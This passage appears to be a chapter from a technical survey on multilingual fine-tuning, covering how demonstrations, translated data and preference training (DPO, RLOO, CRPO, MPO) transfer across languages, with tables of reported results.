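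## How many demonstrations in how many languages

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on English demonstrations and a user then asks it a question in Swahili. A useful response must answer the question, be in Swahili, and read naturally to a Swahili speaker. Demonstrations can teach all of this, but the number needed varies greatly. A few dozen can improve instruction-following in a language the model already knows, while thousands may not be enough for a language that barely appeared in pretraining.

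### Forty examples in a set of thousands

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 4,640 English demonstrations into 11 languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Estonian and Swahili. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each language's version, starting each time from PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages.

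For each test language, a larger PaLM 2 model compared every model's answers with those of the model trained entirely in that language. Ties counted as half a win, so a score of 50% means the two were equally good. Each model trained on only one language could follow instructions in other languages to some extent. Even the model trained on Hindi, which had the lowest average, scored over 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages.

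The researchers next kept the number of examples fixed and replaced some of the English ones with examples in other languages. Replacing 1% of them, about 40 examples and fewer than four per language, clearly improved scores in the other languages. When they repeated this with only six training languages, scores also rose in the six languages they had left out. They also tried splitting the examples equally among a growing number of languages. Scores in unseen languages approached 50% with three or four training languages and then levelled off.

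Four demonstrations presumably show a model that the behaviour it is learning in English applies in other languages too. They are too few to teach it Estonian, so they help only if it can already write the language. All 12 languages were among the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data. The baseline also limits the result, because a score of 50% in Estonian means parity with a model trained on machine-translated Estonian. Native speakers checked the quality of these baseline models in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew, but not in Estonian or Swahili.

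Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with models pretrained mostly on English, such as Llama 2 and Falcon. Ji and Chen (2024) report in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?* that the 2023 study found fine-tuning on as few as three languages was enough for cross-lingual transfer.

### Answering in the language of the question

Shaham and colleagues' models consistently answered in the language of the prompt, whatever language their demonstrations were in. Models with less multilingual pretraining are less reliable. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, measured this separately from the quality of the answers. They machine-translated the 52,000 demonstrations in Alpaca into eight languages and compared four ways of using the data:

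- a separate model for each language
- one model trained on all nine languages, at the same total cost
- one model trained only on English, at a ninth of that cost
- one model trained on a random 52,000 examples from the nine-language mixture, also at a ninth of the cost.

GPT-3.5 scored each answer from 1 to 3, and the researchers changed the score to zero if a language-identification program found that the answer was in the wrong language. This lowered the English-only models' scores far more than the others', so these models were often giving reasonable answers in the wrong language. They did fairly well in Spanish and French but very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and, with most base models, Chinese. The random mixture had only about 5,800 examples per language and took no more compute to train on, but the models trained on it were much more reliable across languages.

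Whether one multilingual model beat separate models for each language depended on the training method. With LoRA, separate models were ahead in only 2 of 30 combinations of language and base model at around 7 billion parameters. With full fine-tuning of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, separate models were generally better at the smallest sizes and at 7 billion parameters. Each language had only 50 test prompts, so small differences mean little.

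### Adding languages without removing English

If the total number of training examples is fixed, adding a language leaves fewer examples for English, so a fall in English scores could mean either that languages interfere with one another or that the model saw too little English. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every language the same number of examples, all translations of the same content. It reports 220 SFT runs on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using up to ten languages. The two tasks were grade-school mathematics, with 10,000 training examples per language, and writing API calls, a form of tool call, with about 3,000.

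The table shows the median change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding one other language to English. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the two-language model beat the English-only one.

| Test language | API calls | Mathematics | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 | 87.5% |
| A different non-English language | +3.4 | +1.6 | 74.4% |
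| English | +0.9 | +3.4 | 75.0% |

The improvement in English is the most surprising result. But adding a second language also doubles the number of examples, so the model trains on each problem in two wordings. A control using English paraphrases of the problems would show how much of the gain depends on the second language.

As the number of languages grew, accuracy levelled off in widely used languages but kept improving in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Accuracy clearly declined only on API calls with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, after four or five languages. Scores on these tasks depend only on a final number or an exactly matching API call, so they do not measure how well a model writes a language.

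Earlier results with BLOOM show that the training budget matters. Ji and Chen trained 52 versions of its 7-billion-parameter model, adding one language each time from Bactrian-X, a dataset with about 65,000 examples per language. On two of three multiple-choice reasoning tests, average accuracy tended to rise with the number of languages. *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, also from 2024, instead fixed the amount of computation and reported that BLOOM-7B's performance peaked at 13 or 14 languages and then declined, and that using all 52 was never best. The two results are compatible if the languages added later helped only when they did not reduce the data for the others.

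Some models also need far more examples than PaLM 2 did. Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data were about 42% English in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*. The model did better with 64,000 examples per language than with about 1,000. This is evidence against the hypothesis that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and needs only a few examples to learn the style of an assistant. Training on parallel data in five languages improved cross-lingual instruction-following by up to 9.9% compared with training on one, though the five-language sets were also five times as large.

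In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) studied models of up to 35 billion parameters on summarization, instruction-following and mathematics. They conclude that cross-lingual transfer depends on the combination of training settings, not on any one variable.

*Multi-SFT* (2026) compares a multilingual mixture with a baseline that has a larger share of English. The multilingual mixture had the higher average on multilingual tests for seven of nine models, and the baseline had the higher average in English, also for seven of nine. A single test can change which average is higher. One 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.0 on the multilingual tests with the multilingual mixture and 36.5 with the baseline. The lead came from M-ALERT, a safety test, where the model scored 43.6 with the multilingual mixture and 29.0 with the baseline.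 Without that test, the baseline would be ahead, 37.6 to 36.1.

### Languages that are rare in pretraining

Training on other languages is a weaker substitute for training on the target language when the target language is rare. Dhaliwal and colleagues compared models trained on English and the test language with models trained on nine languages that did not include the test language. For Spanish and Japanese, the nine-language models always did at least as well. For Bengali and Swahili, they matched the two-language models in five of eight cases (62.5%) and never beat them. The eight cases cover two languages, two tasks and two models, so the exact share is uncertain.

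A regression over all the runs gives a rough estimate of each effect. Including the test language in the training data added 8.9 points of accuracy, and going from one training language to ten, regardless of which languages, added about 3.6. Model size had a much larger effect, with a tenfold increase in parameters adding about 30 points.

Ji and Chen's results suggest that pretraining also limits how much a language gains from fine-tuning on others. Basque and Haitian Creole appeared in BLOOM's pretraining data but not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on other languages improved accuracy in both, although adding more languages brought little further gain. Quechua appeared in neither, and its accuracy stayed close to the base model's however many languages the fine-tuning data included. Among other languages missing from pretraining, Estonian, Italian and Thai improved once the fine-tuning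 data included them, but Turkish did not.

They also report that similarity between languages predicted some results better than the number of languages did. For Swahili on one test, accuracy correlated at 0.56 with the number of training languages and at 0.96 with their total genetic similarity to Swahili. But their formula includes Swahili itself in that total once it is in the training data. Since few of the other languages are related to Swahili, the higher correlation may mostly reflect the benefit of training on Swahili. Shaham and colleagues found no significant link between transfer and either language similarity or the amount of pretraining data, but all their main test languages were fairly common in pretraining.

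Direct training has limits too. In the earlier experiment on seven low-resource languages, SFT with roughly 13,600 examples per language more than doubled Llama-3.1-8B's average score, but only to 16.1%.

### Where the demonstrations come from

The most direct source of demonstrations is a native speaker who writes both the prompt and the answer. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues note that lower-resource languages lack both such datasets and instruction-tuned models that could generate fluent text as a replacement. Developers therefore often translate English data. In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo used a multilingual language model to translate instruction and preference datasets into Finnish.

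Machine translation tends to be worst for the languages with the least native data. *The Art of Asking* (2025) scored machine-translated prompts in 12 languages with an automatic quality metric, using 100 prompts per language. German scored 91.5, Latvian 68.1 and Basque 62.5. Having a model rewrite the prompts to sound more natural raised the Basque score by 2.9 points but lowered the Czech score by about as much. The metric measures how well a translation matches its source, so a lower score after rewriting does not necessarily mean the Czech is worse.

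Some content does not translate well. DeepL, a commercial translation service, translated some of the variable names in computer code when Weber and colleagues used it on 1,030 demonstrations. They add that jokes and poems often cannot be translated directly. Chen and colleagues warn that translation can change the nature of a task such as correcting grammar. For example, a translation system might fix the mistake that the model is supposed to find.

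Another approach is to have a stronger model write the answer in the target language. For Bactrian-X, the developers machine-translated the prompts and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the answers. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a European model whose developers combined public datasets, including Bactrian-X, with new examples that GPT-4o generated from question-and-answer collections. Of the new instructions, 20% are in English and the rest are in the target language.

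Translating only the prompt keeps SFT from teaching the model to write awkwardly translated questions, since the loss normally covers only the answer. The model can still learn to give the wrong answer if the translation changed the question's meaning. When the answer is a translation, the model learns to reproduce every token of it.

### How SFT learns a translator's habits

Translated text often carries traces of the source language, which linguists call translationese. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) summarizes research showing that machine-translated text has less varied sentence structure than human translations and a poorer vocabulary than native text. Simple classifiers can tell it from native writing and identify the source language.

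A Swedish writer might express "at the end of the day", in the sense of "ultimately", as "när allt kommer omkring", while a word-for-word translation gives "i slutet av dagen". Suppose for simplicity that each phrase is a single token, and that the pretrained model gives the idiomatic phrase a probability of 0.95 and the literal one 0.05. If the demonstration contains the literal phrase, the loss is −log 0.05, or 3.00, and the gradient on that phrase's logit has a size of 0.95. If it contains the idiomatic phrase, the loss and the size of the gradient are both 0.05. SFT therefore changes the model most where the translator's Swedish is less idiomatic than the model's.

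Repetition makes this worse. Other examples can outweigh a random typo, but a translation system tends to translate a phrase the same way every time. As in the Canberra example, the model learns to use the literal phrase about as often as it appears in the demonstrations.

The probability loss would shrink the gradient on the literal phrase to a twentieth of its size, but in a language the model knows poorly, it would also shrink the gradient on many correct words.

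Experiments on Swedish suggest that this harm is real. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, tested models throughout training with pairs of sentences that differed in how acceptable or idiomatic they were. One model, which Kunz published as *smollm 135m cpt fineweb swedish smol smoltalk*, continued training on Swedish web text and finished with one epoch of SFT on machine-translated demonstrations. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* cites this work as evidence that models fine-tuned on translated instructions develop weaker preferences for natural, idiomatic language.

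Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, since pretraining web text also contains a lot of machine translation. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann found that smaller Swedish and multilingual models often favoured the translated-sounding version of a sentence. The models chose the human alternative more often when they did not see the English source.

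Better training targets can reduce the problem. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) used GPT-4 to polish the existing reference translations before SFT on a translation task. This made the models' translations more natural, and it helped more than polishing their output afterwards. Training on translations that GPT-4 had written from scratch did not help and sometimes made the output less natural. Polishing requires a model that can recognize and write natural text in the target language, which limits its use in the languages with the worst translations.

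### How to spend 50,000 demonstrations

Suppose a developer can afford 50,000 demonstrations for a model that must answer in 23 languages. The table compares three equal splits. The predictions are extrapolations, because none of these experiments used exactly this budget and set of languages.

| Training languages | Examples per language | What the experiments predict | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
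| 1 (English) | 50,000 | Good English. Elsewhere, a strongly multilingual model should transfer some ability, but a mostly English one may answer in the wrong language. | Shaham and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| 5 | 10,000 | Most of the available transfer to common languages, with weaker results in rare languages outside the five. | Shaham and colleagues; Dhaliwal and colleagues |
| 23 | About 2,170 | Direct training in every language, but possibly lower average accuracy than with fewer languages. | Ji and Chen; *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* |

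The risk in the last row depends on the base model. BLOOM-7B got worse beyond 14 languages under a fixed budget, which suggests that 23 is too many. But in 8 of 12 languages, PaLM 2-S did about as well when tuned on all 12 as when tuned on only one, even though the 12-language mix had fewer than 400 examples per language.

The developer must also decide whether to repeat content across languages. Translating the same 2,174 prompts into 23 languages produces about 50,000 demonstrations but only 2,174 different tasks. Using 50,000 different prompts, each in one language, produces 50,000 different tasks. Shaham and colleagues used each prompt in only one language in their mixtures. Parallel translations make an experiment cleaner, but that isn't a reason to use them in a product.

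The languages do not need equal shares either. Suppose that 18 of the 22 non-English languages are common in pretraining and four are rare. Giving 500 demonstrations to each common language and 5,000 to each rare one would leave 21,000 for English. The common languages would still have far more than the handful of examples that helped PaLM 2. The rare ones would get the direct training that seems to matter most for them, and the developer could concentrate its spending on native writers in those languages, where machine translation is least reliable.

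## How preference training transfers between languages

Spreading preference pairs over 23 languages involves the same trade-off as spreading demonstrations. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, measured this trade-off in one of the first large experiments on multilingual preference training. They started from Aya 23 8B, an open Cohere model that had gone through pretraining and SFT in 23 languages but no preference training.

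### One, five or 23 languages

Dang and colleagues took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Two Cohere models answered each prompt. Command, which works best in English, answered in English, and the researchers translated its answer. Command R+, a multilingual model, answered directly in the prompt's language. A reward model, whose rankings matched GPT-4 Turbo's 87.3% of the time, picked the preferred response.

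Three of the four training sets had 50,000 prompts each. One was entirely in English, another had 10,000 prompts each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, and the third had about 2,200 in each of the 23 languages. The fourth set had 230,000 prompts, with 10,000 in each of the 23 languages.

The researchers trained on each set with DPO and with RLOO, an online reinforcement learning method. RLOO samples answers from the current model, scores them with the reward model, and compares each score with the average of the others. With two samples per prompt, as in this experiment, and R standing for the reward minus the KL penalty, the update follows

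½ × [ R(y_1) − R(y_2) ] × [ ∇ log π(y_1 | x) − ∇ log π(y_2 | x) ]

This has the same form as a DPO update, but the pair is always fresh and its weight is the difference in reward.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original Aya 23 on 200 questions per language. The table gives percentages averaged over all 23 languages.

| Training languages | Prompts | DPO wins | DPO losses | RLOO wins | RLOO losses |
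|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (English) | 50,000 | 43.3 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 38.9 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 43.8 | 39.1 | 54.4 | 35.8 |
| 23 | 50,000 | 47.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| 23 | 230,000 | 50.2 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 37.0 |

The judge could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% does not mean training made the model worse. The English-only DPO model won 43.3% of comparisons, lost 40.6% and tied 16.1%. Counting each tie as half a win, as Shaham and colleagues did, would give the four DPO models win rates of 51.4%, 52.4%, 55.0% and 55.6%.

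DPO improved as the number of languages grew, and slightly more with extra prompts. RLOO got most of its gain from training on five languages, though its win rate on summarization rose from 65.1% with five to 70.7% with 23. The largest RLOO run got much worse after half an epoch, and Dang and colleagues suspect that it over-optimized the reward model. The table gives results from each run's best checkpoint.

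The evidence that preference training transfers to languages missing from the training data is much stronger for RLOO than for DPO. After English-only training, DPO won 42.9% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 40.9%. This 2.0-point lead has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, so it could be chance. RLOO's lead was 7.3 points. After training on five languages, the lead in the 18 unseen languages was 3.8 points for DPO and 19.4 for RLOO.

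The published averages also imply that DPO led by about 4 points and RLOO by about 13 across Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese combined, all of which were in the five-language set. Unseen languages therefore improved about as much as these four, or more. The four-language estimates are noisy, but the comparison suggests that much of what the models learned was not specific to a language.

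In English, DPO's win rate fell from 52.0% with English-only training to 44.5% when 23 languages shared the same budget. Dang and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO is prone to interference between languages. But the 23-language set had only about 2,200 English prompts, and a shortage of English data would explain the drop equally well. When the researchers raised English to 10,000 prompts and kept the other languages, DPO won 57.5%, its best English result. RLOO's English win rate rose from 47.5% to 53.0% when the 23 languages shared the fixed budget. Each win rate was measured on only 200 questions, so its standard error is about 3.5 points.

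The DPO and RLOO runs differed in several ways. The RLOO model trained on its own answers, while the DPO model trained on answers from Command and Command R+. RLOO's tuned learning rate was also ten times DPO's. Swamy and colleagues' experiment, which used the DPO loss both offline and online, is better evidence that online data help, though it covered only English summaries.

### Preferred, or merely not translated

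The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. A model could therefore predict most of the non-English labels by recognizing translated text, without judging the answer's quality.

Suppose DPO taught a model only to make translated answers less likely. The loss would be lowest at a margin of log(0.91/0.09), or 2.31, for every pair, which would reduce the expected loss from 0.693 at the start of training to 0.303. The model could therefore achieve more than half of the possible reduction in loss without learning anything about the content of the answers.

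Dang and colleagues designed the pairs this way to steer the model away from translationese. They suspected that translation artifacts had held back Okapi, an earlier project that translated both the prompts and the answers. Penalizing these artifacts is useful because SFT on translated demonstrations can introduce them, but it also makes it harder to isolate the effect of adding languages. English-only pairs contain no translated answers, so they cannot train a model to avoid translationese. Part of DPO's improvement from one language to 23 may come from learning to avoid it rather than from training on more languages.

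RLOO partly avoids the problem because it uses the prompts and the reward model but not the pairs. The DPO results lack a control trained on pairs in which both answers were written directly in the target language.

### Ranking English answers too

Ordinary Korean preference pairs contain two Korean answers, so they give DPO no direct reason to make an English answer to a Korean question less likely. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, add the English versions of both answers. Their method, cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO), ranks four answers to each prompt in the target language, from best to worst:

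1. the preferred answer in the target language
2. the preferred answer in English
3. the rejected answer in the target language
4. the rejected answer in English

Four answers make six pairs. With s for an answer's implicit reward and w for a pair's weight, the loss is

L = −(1 − α) × log π(answer 1 | x) − α × sum over pairs of w × log σ( s_better − s_worse )

The second term is a weighted sum of DPO losses, and the first is a likelihood term for the best answer.

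The weights matter because the ranking places a good English answer above a bad Korean one. If all six pairs had equal weight, the net pushes on the four answers would start in the ratio +3, +1, −1, −3, so training would make the good English answer more likely as a reply to a Korean question. Lee and colleagues found that equal weights did worse than their ranking weights and led to answers in the wrong language.

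Ranking losses usually base the weight of a pair of answers on the difference in their values of 2^label − 1. With labels of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and leaving out a further factor for position in the ranking, the pushes become +17, +1, −7 and −11. The push towards English falls from a third to a seventeenth of the push towards the best answer.

For each of five languages, the researchers used gpt-5-chat to translate 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and trained on 90% of them, together with the English originals. They compared CRPO with DPO on the same English and target-language pairs. The table gives win rates against the SFT model on 805 questions, judged by gpt-5-chat and adjusted for answer length.

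| Language | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, CRPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, CRPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 57.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| Indonesian | 57.9 | 63.8 | 59.2 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Korean | 54.3 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 68.5 | 51.5 | 62.9 |
| Swahili | 38.6 | 44.1 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 28.0 | 50.8 |
| Bengali | 34.9 | 37.5 | 34.8 | 53.9 | 24.6 | 48.7 |

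In Swahili and Bengali, all three models did worse after DPO than after SFT alone. Lee and colleagues attribute this to unstable training when a model knows too little of the language. The squeezing effect is one possible mechanism, because such a model gives low probability to many of the tokens that DPO pushes down. CRPO did better than DPO in every case in the table, but in these two languages it clearly beat SFT only with Llama-3.

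On held-out pairs, CRPO raised the probability of the preferred responses, while the other methods left it close to its level after SFT. The likelihood term probably contributed, although CLO, an earlier cross-lingual method with a similar term, did not raise that probability. CRPO also learns from six comparisons per prompt, so it needs more computation than DPO on the same data.

Using gpt-5-chat as both translator and judge could inflate the win rates, but all the methods trained on the same translations. Scores from a separate reward model also mostly favored CRPO. In Swahili, Llama-3 averaged −0.49 after SFT, −0.21 after DPO and 1.12 after CRPO. By that measure DPO slightly improved the model, so its harm in Swahili is less certain than the win rate suggests.

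### Giving less weight to doubtful pairs

Translation errors can make a preference label wrong or meaningless, and one remedy is to discard bad translations. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hindi project that used SFT followed by DPO, where training on 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones.

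Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, keep every pair and change the loss instead. Confidence-aware preference optimization (CAPO) drops the reference model and adds a ratio of log-probabilities:

L = −log σ( β × [ log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) ] + α × log π(y_w | x) / log π(y_l | x) )

The researchers built their training data from machine translations from English that translators had corrected. The corrected version was the preferred response, and the raw machine translation was the rejected one. This gave them human preferences without paying for new labels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 pairs in each of eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish and Vietnamese.

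On a multilingual version of MT-Bench, the model averaged 7.03 out of 10 before training, 7.09 after DPO and 7.40 after CAPO. Nearly half of CAPO's lead over DPO came from Chinese, where CAPO scored 7.62 and DPO scored 6.60. In three languages absent from the training data, CAPO led by 0.47 in both French and Japanese and by 0.02 in Spanish. The tests were small, with 80 samples per language.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that CAPO ranked validation pairs correctly more often than DPO, by 16% on average. They counted a pair as correct if the preferred response had the higher log-probability, without using a reference model. This measure favours CAPO, which trains on that comparison directly, whereas DPO trains on changes relative to the reference.

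The explanation for the gains is doubtful. The ratio is meant to be large when the preferred response is clearly better. That works for positive scores, such as the rewards of 5 and 4 in one of the paper's examples, but log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio is smaller when the preferred response is more likely. If the preferred response has a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −40, the ratio is 0.5, and if the values are swapped, it is 2.

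With their settings of β = 0.1 and α = 2, the expression inside the sigmoid is 3 for the correctly ranked pair and 2 for the wrongly ranked one, which gives weights of 0.05 and 0.12. Without the ratio, the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88, so the ratio mainly shrinks the updates on pairs that the model gets wrong. Worse, differentiating the loss for the wrongly ranked pair shows that training on it doesn't push the preferred response up or down, and pushes the rejected one up.

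This reversal disappears for long answers, because the ratio changes more slowly as the log-probabilities grow in magnitude. If the code follows the printed formula, CAPO's advantage probably comes from gentler updates or the lack of a reference model. Gentler updates could still help with noisy pairs, since a mislabeled pair often looks like one the model ranks wrongly.

### Starting from other languages' preferences

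CRPO's training data included about 2,700 preference pairs in each target language. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) use only 100 pairs in the target language. They first train on languages with plenty of pairs, then run DPO on those 100.

Ordinary multitask training would minimize the average loss over the first set of languages. Lin and colleagues use an established method called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which minimizes the average loss after a trial update in each language:

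meta-loss(θ) = average over languages of L( θ − a × ∇L(θ; language); language )

Here θ stands for the model's weights and a for the size of the trial update.

A model with one weight, θ, shows the difference between multitask training and MAML. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 in the first language and 0.1 × (θ − 10)² in the second, so the best weights are 0 and 10. Multitask training settles at 1.67, close to the best weight for the first language, because that language's loss is steeper. With a = 0.5, a trial update covers half the distance to the best weight in the first language but only a tenth in the second. MAML therefore gives a starting weight of 3.93, which is closer than 1.67 to the best weight for the second language, where training is slower.

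The researchers trained the model on 12,000 pairs from Okapi in each of four Romance languages, then adapted it to a new language. The table gives win rates against the original model, as percentages.

| Model | Target language | DPO on 100 pairs only | Multitask training, then DPO | MAML, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Arabic | 53.7 | 61.1 | 75.4 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Indonesian | 49.0 | 63.6 | 76.9 |
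| Gemma 3 270M | Kannada | 59.3 | 57.4 | 78.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | French | 52.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Catalan | 50.4 | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Romanian | 57.3 | 58.2 | 62.8 |

The largest gains come from a very small model. On BLOOM, MAML led multitask training by 1.4 to 4.6 points. With 40,000 target-language pairs, multitask training beat MAML by 2 to 3 points in all three languages. Lin and colleagues expected MAML's advantage to fade once the target language had more pairs than the earlier training had used.

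They also varied the source languages but kept French as the target. Four Romance languages worked no better than a set of Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or a set of Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. This fits Dang and colleagues' results, which also suggest that much of what transfers is not specific to a language.

A reward model trained on the full preference dataset scored all these answers, so the win rates measure how well a model learned that dataset's preferences. A fluent speaker might judge the answers differently. Okapi is also the translated dataset whose quality Dang and colleagues doubted.

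### English pairs that made other languages less toxic

Transfer looks different in safety training, because success depends on which behaviour the developer wants to change. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models prompts likely to lead to toxic text, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The table shows the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one continuation as toxic.

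| Model | Before DPO | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained under 2% of their parameters. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Training also made the continuations less predictable to a separate language model, which suggests they were less fluent. Those of the Llama models and Aya 23 became less varied as well.

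Li and colleagues trace the transfer to the feed-forward layers of the network. Each neuron in such a layer has a key vector and a value vector. The key vector determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current text, and the value vector determines which tokens the neuron makes more likely:

layer output = sum over neurons of (activation × value vector)

"Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages" identifies neurons whose value vectors promote toxic words in several languages and whose key vectors respond to toxic prompts in several languages. DPO on English data reduced the activation of these neurons. Because the same neurons contribute to toxic text in Spanish or Chinese, the training also reduces toxicity in those languages.

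If this account is right, transfer should be weaker where a model represents a language differently from English. One test of this used sentence retrieval, which measures how well a model's internal representations match a sentence to its translation. Retrieval accuracy correlated strongly with the fall in toxicity. A developer could therefore estimate transfer before training, using translated sentences but no preference pairs in the target language.

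Earlier research on detoxification with SFT found limited transfer, but it used models such as M2M100, a translation system. The difference in results may come from the model rather than the loss.

### Refusing harmful requests

Li and colleagues note that refusals of harmful requests have transferred poorly from English, even to Chinese. Lemofouet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review. A refusal depends on the model detecting that a request is harmful in the user's language, whereas detoxification can work by suppressing words the model was about to produce.

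*MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's safety across languages using the reward gap, which is the average log-probability per token of a safe answer minus that of an unsafe one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. In English, the average token in a safe answer was therefore almost five times as probable as one in an unsafe answer, but in Swahili it was only 5% more probable. Harmful requests succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili.

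Their method, multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), trains each language to match the English gap:

L = ( β × gap in target language − gap in English )² + change in English hidden embeddings

The first term of MPO's loss is a squared error like IPO's, but its target is the gap for the English version of the same pair, computed with a frozen copy of the model. MPO therefore needs a model that is already safe in English, and it copies any mistakes in the English gaps. The last term is the squared distance that training moves the final hidden embedding of each English prompt, which helps preserve the model's English abilities.

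The training data were 700 safety pairs, made up of 100 English pairs and their machine translations into six languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from MultiJail, a multilingual test, that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training with each loss. Lower is better, and the average covers six languages.

| Training | Average | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
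| None | 31.9 | 14.6 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| SFT | 22.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| KTO | 18.6 | 4.8 | 30.8 | 42.9 |
| DPO | 14.7 | 6.4 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 9.5 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| MPO | 6.0 | 2.2 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

SFT, KTO and DPO all lowered the average but left the Swahili rate about the same or raised it, even though the training data included Swahili. ORPO and MPO cut the Swahili rate by roughly half or more. On Gemma-2-9B, which was safer to begin with, SFT and DPO barely changed the average of 11.0%, while MPO cut it to 6.8%.

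The test counts an attack as failed only if the model gives a meaningful refusal. An irrelevant reply therefore counts as a successful attack, so part of the Swahili rate may reflect poor comprehension rather than willingness to help. Zhao and colleagues also tested general ability. MPO changed scores on conversation and knowledge tests very little, and accuracy on mathematics questions in the six other languages rose from 40.1% to 44.7%. None of these tests is designed to detect refusals of harmless requests, a common side effect of safety training.

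Preference pairs are not always available, even through translation. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* gives the example of Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, for which pairs are hard to collect. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO for Singlish and found that SFT followed by KTO was safer than DPO and needed fewer examples. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the combination reduced toxicity by 99%. *Safe at the Margins* also introduced KTO-S, a variant meant to make training more stable.

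KTO's advantage in Singlish may come from its ability to use unpaired answers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, every method trained on the same complete pairs, and KTO did worse than DPO on Llama-3.1 and about the same on Gemma-2.

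## Labelling preferences in languages without annotators

English has large collections of human preference judgments, but for most languages nobody has gathered any. Multilingual experiments usually get their labels by translating English pairs or by scoring answers with a reward model. Both methods rely on English judgments, which may not carry over well to other languages. Where they don't, experiments need another source of labels.

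### Reward models trained on English preferences

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human judgments in one language and used them to improve language models in another. They mainly tested summarization, using human ratings in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They used each reward model for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. They did not test DPO, though a developer could build DPO pairs from the same scores.

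Native or advanced speakers compared the new answers with the SFT model's, and in the best cases they preferred the new ones more than 70% of the time. The researchers also tried translating the rating data and training a reward model in the target language. Averaged over all 30 pairs of different languages, best-of-n beat the SFT model 58.8% of the time with the transferred reward model and 57.5% with the translated data. The difference is small, but transfer also takes less work because one reward model can serve every language.

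A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can exploit the flaws of a reward model that shares its language. If a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a Spanish model can learn to use them, but a German model would rarely write them. The evidence for this is thin, because word counts alone explained almost as much of the variation in scores when the reward model and the text were in different languages (63%) as when they shared one (65%).

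A reward model's accuracy on held-out judgments was also a poor predictor of its usefulness, with a rank correlation of only 0.1 on summarization. In dialogue, some reward models were less accurate than a rule based on answer length, yet best-of-n with them still improved the answers. All the languages were fairly well resourced, and the researchers expect weaker transfer for questions whose best answer depends on culture.

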